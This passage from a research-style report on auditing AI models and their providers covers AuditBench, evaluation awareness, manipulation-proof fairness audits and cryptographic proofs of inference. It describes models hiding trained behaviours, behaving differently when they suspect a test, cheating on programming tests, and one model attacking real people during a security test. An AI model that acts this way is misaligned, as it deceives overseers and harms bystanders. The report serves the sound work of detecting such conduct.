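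Later that year, Bricken and colleagues made the game repeatable by replacing the human auditors with AI agents, which investigated the same model. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, extended this approach to 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that it usually doesn't disclose when questioned. Their agent, which runs on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, investigates a model until it has written 25,000 tokens, then makes ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run succeeds if any guess is right. They ran the agent 16 times on each model with each set of tools.

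Every version of the agent could chat with the model and set its system prompt. The table shows how success changed when the researchers added a tool.

| Tool added to chat | Uses the model's internals? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, with a helper | No | 58.0% |
| Getting the model to write the user's messages, with a helper | No | 53.2% |
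| Writing the start of the model's reply, with a helper | No | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without the helper | No | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated auditing tool | No | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

The helper is a second model that writes a varied set of prompts, runs them all and gives the agent the results. Without the helper, the agent used the same tools poorly. In two-thirds of the runs where it could have asked the audited model to continue raw text, it never did.

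The best query-only tools beat every tool that used the model's internals, but this doesn't show that the internals contain less information than the model's answers. The agent could have ignored any extra tool and kept chatting with the model, so if a tool lowered its success rate, the agent must have been using its time badly. For example, models steered towards honesty often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted effort on these false leads. On the models that were easiest to audit, tools that used internals raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. Sheshadri and colleagues expect more capable agents to need less help from a scaffold, so a newer agent might get more out of both kinds of tool.

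Success also depended heavily on whether a model had learned its behaviour from documents describing it or from example conversations. On one group trained on documents, the agent succeeded in 86.6% of runs with its best tool. On the hardest group, which was trained on conversations and had the stronger training against confessing, it averaged 22.2% across all the tools, and no tool added more than 2.1 points to what chat alone achieved. An outside auditor doesn't know which of these groups, if any, a commercial model resembles.

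For an API auditor, 35.5% is probably a better guide than 58.0%, because the three best tools require sending text outside the usual chat format or writing the start of the reply. Many chat endpoints allow neither. The benchmark also doesn't measure false accusations, which ruined the sandbagging game. All 56 models have a hidden behaviour, so the results can't show how often the agent would accuse a model that has none. With ten guesses per run, even a successful agent usually makes several wrong accusations.

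### Knowing what to look for

In the same study, the trained behaviours were easier to detect when the tester knew what to look for. To check that the training had worked, Sheshadri and colleagues generated 50 scenarios designed to bring out each model's particular behaviour. All 56 models showed their behaviour more strongly than the original model did, so about 50 queries per model were enough to reveal a difference. An agent that didn't know the behaviour in advance found it about a third of the time.

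Some behaviours show up in ordinary conversation, so an auditor can find them without a hint. One group of models put so much weight on animal welfare that they withheld information from users who might harm animals, and the agent identified this by chatting with them in 60 of 64 runs. Other behaviours appear only if the auditor raises the right subject. One model expressed scepticism about regulation, but only of AI, and only when the conversation turned to specific laws. The agent found this by chatting in one of 16 runs. At that rate, an auditor would need 47 runs for a 95% chance of finding it at least once, and those runs could produce as many as 470 guesses with no indication of which one was right.

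A tool helps most when it gives the auditor a missing hint about what to test. One model gave researchers from Anthropic only positive feedback and treated everyone else normally. The auditing agent rarely found this by chatting with the model, and none of the tools that used the model's internals helped. But when the agent had the model write the user's side of a conversation, it produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies, and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

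Even with relevant evidence, though, an agent may not form the right hypothesis. One model became much more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the agent mistook it for flattery. Another model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only passed the listed tests. A tool that breaks activations down into recognisable concepts detected the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles. In both cases, a specific suspicion would have been easy to test.

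Hints can also send a search in the wrong direction. Petri's summaries helped the agent identify models that agree with users who are wrong, raising its success from 17 to 41 of 64 runs. But they reduced its success with models that showed concern for animals from 60 runs to 37, because the agent relied on what Petri had found and explored less on its own. An auditor who starts with a list of known risks could also explore too little beyond it.

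More effort can't always make up for a missing hint either. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, two models can differ in ways that no efficient querying can find.

### When the model suspects a test

A clean test result is weaker evidence of how a model behaves in ordinary use if the model can recognise a test. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), AISI published results from its tests of unreleased models. In 96% of runs in one of these tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to the Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought.

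A model that says it might be in a test doesn't necessarily believe it is, or act on it. But suppose a model behaves well in 300 test runs and mentions that possibility in 96% of them. By the 3/n rule, the rate of bad behaviour in such tests is below 1%. Only 12 of the runs show what the model does when it doesn't mention a test, and 12 clean runs can't rule out a rate of 22% in those cases. Even this assumes that the model suspects a test only when it says so.

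*Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported in June that Chinese models had gone from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

Models can behave worse in tests than in real use, so an auditor can't assume that they behave better in tests and adjust for it. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models working as agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but a correct description of what the evaluation measured made its behaviour much better, and a wrong one made it much worse. The models with the biggest gaps between tests and real use were those that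 most often misidentified the purpose of the test.

A small experiment on a newer model gave a different result. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the LessWrong user peralice (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempts models to cheat. The model took a shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line lowered the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. Peralice calls the findings very tentative, and they come from one environment. The added line also hinted at what the benchmark measured, so the result may not conflict with Hsu and Arnesen's.

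Outside auditors can run this comparison because it needs only queries. A large difference in behaviour between the two versions of the prompt shows that a model's test results depend on how it interprets the situation. A small difference is ambiguous, because the model may behave the same way whether or not it detects a test, or it may have treated both versions as tests.

Developers can look in a model's activations for unspoken suspicion of being tested, but they have so far published little about its effects. Anthropic used an investigator with interpretability tools to review transcripts from its automated audits. In 43% of the Mythos 5.2 transcripts, awareness of being tested appeared to shape a real choice, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. The LessWrong user cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company said little or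 nothing about whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, readers can't tell how far to discount the audit. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, Apollo Research found such high awareness of testing in early versions of Opus 4.6 that it didn't expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

Bad behaviour in a test is still informative. During a security test at AISI in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations that recreated the situation. In them, the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said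 that an attack would harm real people. A model that wrongly decides it is in a simulation can do as much damage as one that knows it isn't, and the paper recommends that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model reasons that nothing is real.

### Reporting a negative result

An auditor who reports a negative finding has to state which behaviours they looked for, because a search provides little evidence about any others. They also have to state where they looked, as Anthropic's internal search for cases of Claude breaking into real systems during security tests shows. In July 2026, the company reported three incidents after scanning about 141,000 transcripts. The scan had missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access, and these contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. *An alignment assessment of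 recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports no other cases "of similar or worse severity", which leaves open the possibility of milder ones.

The report should also describe the auditor's effort, including access, tools and hours. Readers can interpret that effort much better if they know how often the same method finds behaviours that researchers have planted. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden behaviour of the kind in AuditBench, and uses a method that finds 35.5% of such behaviours and never raises false alarms. If the search finds nothing, the chance falls only to 6.7%. With a method that finds 58%, it falls to 4.5%.

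For the frequency limit, the auditor has to allow for a grader that misses some cases. AISI checked its monitor for cheating against examples that people had identified by hand, and treats the number of cases it detects as a lower bound. If a grader recognises a share $s$ of the bad replies, $n$ clean runs give a limit on the true rate of about

$$p \approx \frac{3}{sn}.$$

A report on a hypothetical endpoint might then say that two auditors spent 80 person-hours over two weeks in November, with chat access only. They tested whether the model would help with attack code or favour the developer's staff, and found neither behaviour in 3,000 runs for each. Their grader recognises 60% of planted cases, so the rate of each behaviour in runs like these is below 0.17% with 95% confidence, provided the company treated the auditors like other customers. In half the runs, the model mentioned that it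 might be being tested. Counting only the other half raises the upper limit to 0.33%.

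## What if the provider treats auditors differently?

Most of the tests described so far rely on the provider handling an auditor's requests like anyone else's, but a strategic provider may treat them differently. Let $P(y \mid x, \text{audit})$ be the distribution of replies when an auditor sends prompt $x$, and $P(y \mid x, \text{customer})$ the distribution when a customer sends it. An auditor who sends more queries gets a better estimate of the first distribution, but learns nothing about the second without some reason to think the two are the same.

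The model an auditor tests can differ from the one users get because the provider recognises the audit while it is going on, or because it changes the model afterwards. Volkswagen did the first when software in its diesel cars detected emissions tests and cut pollution during them. The evidence about online services is less clear. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023, since revised) cites researchers who found large discrepancies between TikTok's official API and its public interface during the 2024 European elections. A bug could also cause such discrepancies, but anyone who had used only the API would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

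### Restricting the next model

*Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) considers the case where a company gives its real answers during the audit but may later switch to any model that would have given the same answers. The auditor wants a result that will still be true after the switch.

Suppose an auditor measures the gap between a lender's approval rates for groups A and B. There are four loan applicants, two in each group, and the auditor knows that the lender has five possible models.

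| Model | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 | Gap (A minus B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | approve | approve | approve | approve | 0 points |
| 2 | approve | reject | approve | reject | 0 points |
| 3 | approve | reject | reject | approve | 0 points |
| 4 | approve | approve | approve | reject | 50 points |
| 5 | approve | approve | reject | reject | 100 points |

The lender is using model 2. An auditor who asks about A1 and B1 gets two approvals and correctly estimates that there is no gap. But models 1, 2 and 4 all approve both applicants, so the lender could switch to model 4 without contradicting either answer. If the auditor asks only about A2, the rejection is consistent only with models 2 and 3. Neither has a gap, so the result holds whichever of them the lender uses later.

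In general, let $\mathcal{H}$ be the candidate set, $S$ the auditor's questions, and $\mathcal{H}(h^*, S)$ the candidates that answer those questions as the company's model $h^*$ did. If $\mu(h)$ is the gap under model $h$ and $\hat\mu$ is the auditor's estimate, the audit is manipulation-proof to within $\epsilon$ when

$$\max_{h \in \mathcal{H}(h^*, S)} |\mu(h) - \hat\mu| \le \epsilon.$$

The number of questions this takes in the worst case has a recursive definition. For a set $V$ of remaining candidates, the cost is zero if their gaps all lie within $2\epsilon$ of each other. Otherwise it is

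$$\text{Cost}(V) = 1 + \min_x \max_y \text{Cost}(V[x, y]),$$

where $V[x,y]$ contains the candidates that give answer $y$ to question $x$. The auditor picks the question and an imaginary adversary picks the least helpful answer, as in Angluin's combination lock. With a tolerance of 10 points, the cost in the lending example is three. One question was enough above because the lender happened to reject A2.

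Yan and Zhang prove that an auditor who follows this rule never needs more than $\text{Cost}(\mathcal{H})$ queries, and that no deterministic method can guarantee fewer. This number is at most on the order of $\ln|\mathcal{H}|/\epsilon^2$, so squaring the number of candidates only doubles the bound. Finding the best questions, even approximately, is computationally intractable in general, but they give a more practical randomised method that increases the number of queries by logarithmic factors.

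Audits need the fewest queries when the candidate models have a simple structure. If a lender scores applicants with a weighted sum of $d$ features, an auditor can learn the formula with about $d \log(1/\epsilon)$ queries, under suitable assumptions about the applicants. The lender can then change the gap only slightly without contradicting an earlier answer.

### When clever questions stop helping

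Now suppose the lender could use any rule, and group A has 10,000 applicants. A random sample of 100 gives the group's approval rate to within about 10 points, 95% of the time. But the lender could later reverse any of the other 9,900 decisions. To know the rate to within 25 points however the lender changes the unchecked decisions, the auditor would have to check 5,000 applicants. Yan and Zhang use a similar example to show that a manipulation-proof estimate can require a number of queries that grows with the population, even when an ordinary estimate needs only a fixed number.

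Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, prove that the choice of questions makes no difference for models this flexible. If the auditor has asked about a share $s_A$ of one group and $s_B$ of the other, the range of gaps the company could still produce has width

$$2 - (s_A + s_B).$$

The width starts at 2 because a gap can be anywhere from −1 to 1. Asking about 10% of each group reduces it to 1.8, whichever people the auditor picks. No strategy can beat random sampling, because the answer about one applicant gives no information about any other. The same is true if the auditor doesn't know what kind of model the company uses and so can't exclude any rule.

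Few real models can fit every possible set of answers, so Godinot and colleagues also tested linear models, small neural networks and two kinds of decision tree on three datasets. The more flexible the model, the less a random audit of 10% of the data restricted what the company could do next. On the two larger datasets, the most accurate settings were fairly easy to audit. But a company could choose the settings that were hardest to audit and usually lose less than one percentage point of accuracy.

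Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how far a gap could widen after even the best-planned audit. Let $N$ be the number of decisions that would widen the gap if the company reversed them, $B$ the number of people the auditor can ask about, and $s_{\max}$ the size of the larger group. A company that can use any rule can widen the gap by at least

$$\frac{N - B}{s_{\max}}.$$

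Suppose a lender approves 600 of 1,000 applicants in one group and 500 of 1,000 in the other. Approving the 400 rejected applicants in the first group and rejecting the 500 approved ones in the second would widen the gap, so $N$ is 900. After an audit of 100 people, the lender could still raise the gap from 10 points to 90. The gap could widen less than this in the logistic regression and neural network models that Verma and colleagues tested. Larger audits reduced the possible increase but did not eliminate it.

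All these results assume that the company answers truthfully during the audit. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) relaxes that assumption. Its auditor compares members of different groups and can tolerate some false answers by making extra queries, as long as the chance that the company falsifies any given comparison stays below one half. The paper also answers a question Yan and Zhang left open by showing that the number of queries needed depends partly on how easily candidates can differ from one another on a single comparison, the same property that made the combination lock so slow to open.

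The theorems cover models that give fixed answers from a short list. A developer can change a language model's behaviour on a huge number of prompts without changing its replies to the few thousand an auditor sent, and nobody can list every model the developer might serve next. The approach is more promising for auditing a reseller, if the auditor has good reason to believe the reseller can choose only among a few known models.

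### A false reason that fits the decision

A service that explains its decisions can still be hard to audit, because it can lie about its reasons. *The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) compares such a service to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour but blames their shoes. The paper proves that a customer can't detect the lie from a single decision, even if the stated reason has to be true of the customer and consistent with the decision. If the bouncer blames white shoes, the customer is wearing them, and a rule against white shoes would have kept them out.

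Half of all the rules that use only permitted features fit the decision this customer received, so any of them could serve as an explanation. This is because each rule can be paired with the rule that makes the opposite decision about everybody, and exactly one rule in each pair fits the customer's case.

An auditor can expose a false explanation by comparing two decisions. If a bouncer says he turned someone away for wearing white shoes, but admits someone else who is the same in every permitted respect, including the shoes, then the shoes weren't the real reason. Le Merrer and Trédan prove that any service whose decisions depend on a forbidden feature must treat at least one pair of matching customers differently, although in the worst case an auditor would have to try every possible customer to find that pair.

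They measured how hard the search is with 30 neural networks trained on data about 1,000 German bank customers. The forbidden features were employment, sex and marital status, age, and being a foreigner. Replacing all four with those of another real customer changed the decision 4.25% of the time, while replacing only sex and marital status changed it 0.27% of the time. They estimated that a tester would need 160 pairs of original and altered profiles to be 99% confident of finding one with different decisions when all four features are replaced, and 2,555 when only sex and marital status are. These estimates are higher than the 107 or so and 1,700 or so implied by the average rates because the networks varied a lot. Finding no pair with different decisions doesn't prove that the service ignores the forbidden features.

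Some APIs return a refusal category, which is an explanation of this kind. If a service attributes a refusal to its cyber classifier, an auditor could resend the request with only the user's stated nationality changed. Because replies vary, the auditor would have to send both versions many times and compare the refusal rates.

### How substitution tests fared

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examined how well auditors can detect a provider that secretly replaces a model and tries not to get caught. Most of the substitutes were 8-bit copies of the named model.

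| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Classifier trained to recognise a model's style | 49–52% accuracy at telling 8-bit copies from originals, where guessing gives 50% |
| Asking the model what it is | Replies gave only the model family and developer; questions about size or precision succeeded less than 5% of the time |
| Model Equality Testing | About 5% power, the same as its false-alarm rate, when an 8-bit copy wrote 20% of the replies |
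| Benchmark scores | 78.2% for Llama 3 70B on a general-knowledge test and 77.8% for its 8-bit copy |
| Exact match with a local copy at temperature zero | No exact matches on 100 prompts, so honest providers would fail too |
| Log probabilities | The strongest signal, but they vary with chips and software, and the auditor needs the weights and an API that returns them |

Cai and colleagues conclude that no software-only method works reliably against a determined provider. Their comparison is demanding because it uses an 8-bit copy, which is about the hardest substitute to detect and does the least harm. Researchers have since designed more sensitive tests, such as API-TAIL, but greater sensitivity doesn't help if the provider recognises the audit and answers it with the genuine model.

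### Making an audit hard to recognise

Suppose the provider recognises a share $r$ of an auditor's requests and treats only the rest normally. If all $n$ replies are clean, the 95% limit on the failure rate for ordinary requests becomes about

$$p \approx \frac{3}{(1-r)\,n}.$$

For 300 clean replies, the limit is 1% if the provider recognises none of the requests and 10% if it recognises 90% of them. If it recognises all of them, there is no limit. The auditor doesn't know $r$, the share of requests recognised, so can't report the corrected limit, but can try to make $r$ small.

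Auditors can make it harder for a provider to single them out by sending requests that look like ordinary traffic, as Zhu and colleagues do in their rank-based test. But this makes it harder to use many of the cheapest tests, which rely on prompts that few customers would send, such as the letter "x" every hour. Some requests are also suspicious no matter who sends them. For example, an auditor can't find out whether a service writes attack code without asking for something that looks like attack code.

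Another way is to use ordinary customer accounts. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues prove that an auditor who has only an official audit interface can't detect a provider that makes its answers there look compliant. Their two-source audit compares those answers with what ordinary users see. The two sources may disagree on a share $q$ of comparisons even if the provider is honest, because the auditor can't always match the records correctly. If the provider falsifies a share $\gamma$ of its answers to the auditor, the expected disagreement rises to

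$$\gamma(1-q) + (1-\gamma)q.$$

With $q$ at 5.8% and $\gamma$ at 32%, an auditor who makes 127 comparisons should expect about 43 disagreements instead of 7. The paper reports only a 70% chance of detection for these numbers, although its formula implies near certainty. The auditor has to estimate $q$ without the provider's help, because the provider could exaggerate it to hide the false answers.

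For a language model, the auditor could send the same prompts from an account the provider knows is the auditor's and from an ordinary one, then run an equality test to check whether the two sets of replies come from the same distribution. This works for closed models too, because it needs no reference model. A difference would show that the provider treats the accounts differently, but the reason might be legitimate, as with OpenAI's approved security customers.

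A provider will find it harder to recognise all of five independent auditors than to recognise one, provided the auditors use different prompts and accounts. If each has a 30% chance of escaping notice, there is an 83% chance that at least one of the five will. If they all run the same published test, a provider that recognises one will probably recognise them all. By pooling their results, the auditors could also find inconsistent decisions that none would have seen alone.

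Repeated unannounced checks can detect changes a provider makes after the audit. A provider that serves a cheaper model on half of all days has about a 3% chance of escaping detection in five checks on random days, provided it doesn't recognise the checks and each one can identify the cheaper model. The auditor should use new prompts each time, since a provider could reuse its earlier answers to old ones.

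These measures mainly make deception more expensive. A provider that can't tell which requests are audits has to serve the genuine model to many paying customers too, so it saves less. The auditor still has no guarantee, because the provider may be better at recognising audits than the auditor thinks. The two-source audit guarantees a detection rate only if the provider can't identify the ordinary accounts, and the bound that manipulation-proof auditing guarantees on later changes depends on truthful answers and a complete candidate set.

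### Checking against known answers

An auditor who already knows the right answers can sometimes detect when a provider gives false ones. For example, a lender that wants to hide a gap between two groups has to change some of the decisions it shows the auditor, and some of the changed decisions will be wrong. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which the auditor collects cases with known outcomes and flags the company if it makes more errors on them than a good model should.

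The auditor has to keep these cases private. If the company knows which answers the auditor would find plausible, it can always choose a set of answers that looks both fair and accurate. Even private cases don't help if the correct answers show no gap between the groups, because when the company changes its answers to look fair, it also moves them closer to the correct ones.

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues simulated this with celebrity photos and US census data and found that companies could hide gaps of 10 to 20 points. As the number of audited cases rose to 5,000, the gap a company could hide fell to nearly zero in one of four settings, recognising whether a person was smiling. Models make few errors on that task, so a few extra errors stand out. In the other three settings, companies could still hide part of the gap.

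Checking responses against known answers cannot detect a provider that sends auditors' queries to the genuine model, because that model's responses will be as good as they should be.

### Limits on covert testing

Auditors can't always conceal who they are. In their paper on prior knowledge, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues write that regulators currently have to notify platforms before an audit. The EU's AI Act, for example, lets the European Commission request API access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, but the request has to state its purpose, so the provider knows who is asking. Godinot and colleagues also expect auditors to agree with the platform on the number of queries beforehand.

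Auditors without official powers depend on the provider's terms of service. These terms commonly forbid customers from bypassing rate limits or safeguards, and usage policies forbid many of the requests that make up a safety audit. The provider can suspend the account of an auditor who breaks these rules. Le Merrer and Trédan point out that rate limits and bans can also stop the repeated queries needed to expose a false explanation. An auditor who wants to ask the model for attack code can apply for an approved security account, but then the provider knows who is testing.

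Breaking the terms isn't necessarily a crime. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), researchers wanted to use fake profiles to test job sites for discrimination. A US federal district court held that breaking a website's terms of service doesn't by itself violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and it doesn't stop a company from closing accounts or suing for breach of contract.

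In their two-source paper, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues argue that the law should give auditors access to the interfaces the public uses. They say the AI Act and the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, focus on dedicated audit interfaces. They also suggest that auditors disguise their traffic, for instance by changing network addresses, but an auditor who does this without a legal right may be breaking the provider's terms.

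## What has to be added to queries to verify the rest?

An auditor whom the provider can identify can still ask for more than answers to queries. Useful additions range from a fixed random seed to on-site access at the developer's office.

| What queries leave open | Smallest addition that helps | Whom the auditor must still trust |
|---|---|---|
| Small changes that take too many queries to detect | Log probabilities | The provider, which calculates them |
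| Whether a host runs an open model exactly as claimed | A fixed random seed | The provider, to treat unchecked requests the same way |
| Whether a model is hiding an ability | Fine-tuning access | The provider, to fine-tune the model it actually serves |
| Which closed model wrote an answer | A published commitment to the weights, with an attestation or proof for the answer | The chipmaker or the cryptography, and whoever inspected the committed weights |
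| Whether hidden prompts, filters and token counts are as claimed | An attestation or proof that covers the whole service | The same parties, and whoever checked the service's code |
| What the developer trained the model on, and how it handled problems | Data, documents and conversations with staff | The developer, to hand over complete records |

### Scores, seeds and retraining

Log probabilities mainly reduce the number of queries an auditor needs, since one reply that includes them can replace nearly 2,000 text-only ones. Returning a few of them is much less risky if the API doesn't also let users set token biases, which researchers used to extract a model's last layer. But a dishonest provider can take the log probabilities from the genuine model and the text from a cheaper one.

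A fixed seed leaves less room for cheating. When an endpoint samples at random, many different replies are consistent with the named model. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) describes a method, Token-DiFR, that narrows these down to almost one. Common serving software uses the seed to draw a random number $g_i$ for each token $i$, multiplies it by the temperature $T$, adds the result to the logit $z_i$, and outputs the token with the highest total. Anyone with the weights, the seed and the sampling code can therefore work out which token should have come next.

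1. The auditor sends a prompt and a seed, and the provider returns a reply.
2. The auditor runs a trusted copy of the model once over the prompt and reply together, which gives the logits at every position. This is several times faster than generating the reply.
3. At each position, the auditor adds the same random numbers and finds the token $\hat t$ that the trusted copy would have picked. If the provider returned $t^*$, the score is

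$$\delta = (z_{\hat t} + T g_{\hat t}) - (z_{t^*} + T g_{t^*}).$$

4. The auditor caps very large scores, averages the scores over many tokens, and compares the average with those from setups known to be honest.

Suppose the logits for "Canberra", "Sydney" and "a" are 2, 1 and 0, the temperature is 1, and the seed gives 0.3, 0.9 and −0.2. Adding these to the logits gives 2.3, 1.9 and −0.2, so the reply should be "Canberra". If the provider returns "Sydney", the score is the difference between the two totals, 0.4. Rounding errors can change which total is highest only when the top totals are nearly equal, and then the score is close to zero.

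In Karvonen and colleagues' tests, over 98% of tokens matched exactly. Token-DiFR detected 4-bit weights within 300 tokens, with an AUC above 0.999. A subtler change, storing the model's memory of the text so far at 8 bits, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. On one model, legitimate differences in chips and software were large enough to hide a change in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1.

The method requires no extra computation from the host, and the auditor runs one pass over each reply. But the auditor needs the weights, so outsiders can use the method only on open models. At temperature zero the method works without a seed, so auditors can already check many hosts this way. A dishonest host could respond by serving the genuine model only at temperature zero.

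Fine-tuning access lets an auditor test what a model would do after a little more training, which prompts can't show. In the sandbagging game run by Taylor and colleagues, training on one correct solution brought out the models' hidden abilities. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training. Fine-tuning thus shows what someone who stole the weights, or a customer with the same access as the auditor, could get the model to do. If training doesn't bring out an ability, that is better evidence than a failed prompt that the model lacks it, but different training data might still have worked. The main difficulty is the skilled labour required, since finding good settings can take weeks or months unless the developer shares its code.

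### Tying an answer to a set of weights

None of these additions lets an auditor identify a closed model without having its weights. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of security for hosted models, covers only one defence against dishonest serving that a customer can run without the provider's cooperation. That defence, Model Equality Testing, needs samples from the reference weights.

The provider can start cooperating by publishing a commitment, a short string calculated from the model's weights. Changing a single weight would change the string, and nobody knows a practical way to find different weights that produce the same one. The provider therefore can't claim later that it committed to another model. A simple commitment takes little computation and keeps the weights secret.

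A commitment proves very little on its own, because a provider can commit to one model and serve another. *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) says that a commitment "binds particular weights, not a marketing name". Anyone can check an open model's commitment against the published weights, but someone the public trusts has to inspect a closed model's weights.

Hardware attestation can connect an answer to the commitment. Some chips have a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, that the machine's owner can't read or alter. The chip signs a statement of which program and weights it loaded, and the auditor checks the signature. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu et al., 2026) puts the overhead at about 20% on Nvidia's H100 chips. According to the paper, only certain Nvidia chips support attestation, so a provider that uses Google's or Amazon's own chips would need an expensive redesign.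 The auditor also has to trust the chipmaker.

A zero-knowledge proof replaces trust in the chipmaker with trust in mathematics and in the software that implements it. The provider computes a proof along with the answer, and anyone can check that the committed weights produced that answer without learning the weights. These proofs are slow to compute. Karvonen and colleagues report that one system, zkLLM, takes 803 seconds to prove each token from a model with 13 billion weights, so a reply of 2,000 tokens would take more than 18 days.

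Proving only part of a model's run takes much less computation. Lim and Yong divided one run of Llama 2 70B into 163 chunks. Their program commits to the numbers passed between chunks before the chunks to prove are drawn at random. It proved the first and last chunks and three of the other 161 in 21 minutes, and checking the proof took 46 seconds. If one of those 161 chunks was computed incorrectly, each audit has a 1.9% chance of selecting it, so a 95% chance of catching it would take 160 independent audits.

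The draw that selects which chunks to check has to come from outside the provider. Otherwise a cheating provider can fake a chunk, see which ones are selected, and start again until the draw misses the fake. On the small model GPT-2, each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds. The proof covers an integer version of the model rather than the original, because exact proofs don't work well with the rounded arithmetic of graphics chips. In Lim and Yong's test, the two versions gave the same most likely token only 85% of the time.

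Newer designs try to prove what the provider ran. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) produces spot-checked proofs for individual API responses while the provider keeps its usual number formats, random sampling and batching. The proofs are meant to cover the weights, the hidden prompt and the amount of reasoning without disclosing any of them. In calibration on five models, the checks rejected none of about 3.8 million pieces of honestly run computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) replaces full proofs with a scheme in which the provider commits to all the intermediate numbers and reveals a few along random paths from output to input. This is faster but gives a weaker guarantee for any single answer.

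Even a flawless proof that the committed weights produced an answer doesn't show that the model is safe, because the answer could be attack code written on request. If an auditor has tested the committed model and later answers come with proofs, customers know that they are getting the model the auditor tested, but they still depend on the quality of the tests.

### Proving a few answers at random

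IMMACULATE keeps overhead low by requiring proofs for only a small random sample of answers. A provider that cheats to save money has to do it often, so the sample will eventually include some answers it cheated on.

Before the service opens, the provider publishes a commitment to the full-precision version of its model. With every reply, it sends a commitment to the logits it used to choose each token. This requires the provider to store about a kilobyte per token, which it can delete after a deadline if nobody asks for an audit.

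The auditor sends requests that look like any other customer's, and demands a proof only after a reply has arrived. By then the provider can no longer change the reply or the logits. The provider runs the same text through the full-precision model, which gives a second set of probabilities for every token. Both models must process the same text, because otherwise a tiny rounding difference could lead them to generate different text. The provider then proves that the committed logits lead to the tokens it chose, that the second set of probabilities comes from the committed weights, that the text and the billed token count are consistent with the chosen tokens, and that it measured the distances between the two sets correctly.

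The distance for a token is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two models' probabilities. If the full-precision model gives 67%, 24% and 9%, and the served model gives 60%, 30% and 10%, the distance is 0.07. For an honest 16-bit copy of Llama 3 70B, the distance exceeded 0.1 on 0.017% of tokens. That share rose to 1.7% for an 8-bit copy and 11% when the much smaller Llama 3 8B wrote the replies.

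The auditor flags a reply if too many of its tokens have large distances. This rule caught 1.3% to 10.3% of replies from 8-bit copies and at least 42% of replies from smaller models. Guo and colleagues estimate that it wrongly flags fewer than one in 100,000 honest replies, but they extrapolated that rate from a few thousand.

These detection rates are low, but the chance of catching a cheating provider grows with repeated audits. Suppose a provider cheats on 10% of requests and the rule catches 1% of the bad replies. Each request then has a one-in-1,000 chance of producing a flag. If the auditor makes 3,000 requests a day and tolerates three flags, the provider exceeds the limit on about 35% of days. Its chance of staying within the limit every day for a month is about two in a million. An honest provider would exceed the limit less than once in ten million days.

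Recording and committing to the logits slowed the service by 0.3% to 1%. Each proof took 400 to 900 times as long as generating the original answer, but at a large provider fewer than one request in 100,000 would need a proof. The prototype produced its proofs inside a trusted execution environment on an ordinary processor, although Guo and colleagues say the method needs no trusted hardware. An auditor who doesn't trust such hardware would need zero-knowledge proofs, which take far more computation.

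The method could also settle disputes over bills for hidden reasoning, which statistical tests can't do. A provider that inflated the token count would have to prove that the committed model generated the extra tokens. Guo and colleagues support this with a mathematical argument but did not test it.

Like ordinary queries, the guarantee depends on the provider not recognising the auditor. Letting any customer demand a proof afterwards would help, because the provider could then never be sure that a request was safe to cheat on. The guarantee also doesn't cover rare tampering, so a provider that altered answers for one customer in a million would probably go undetected.

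### Letting the owner do most of the work

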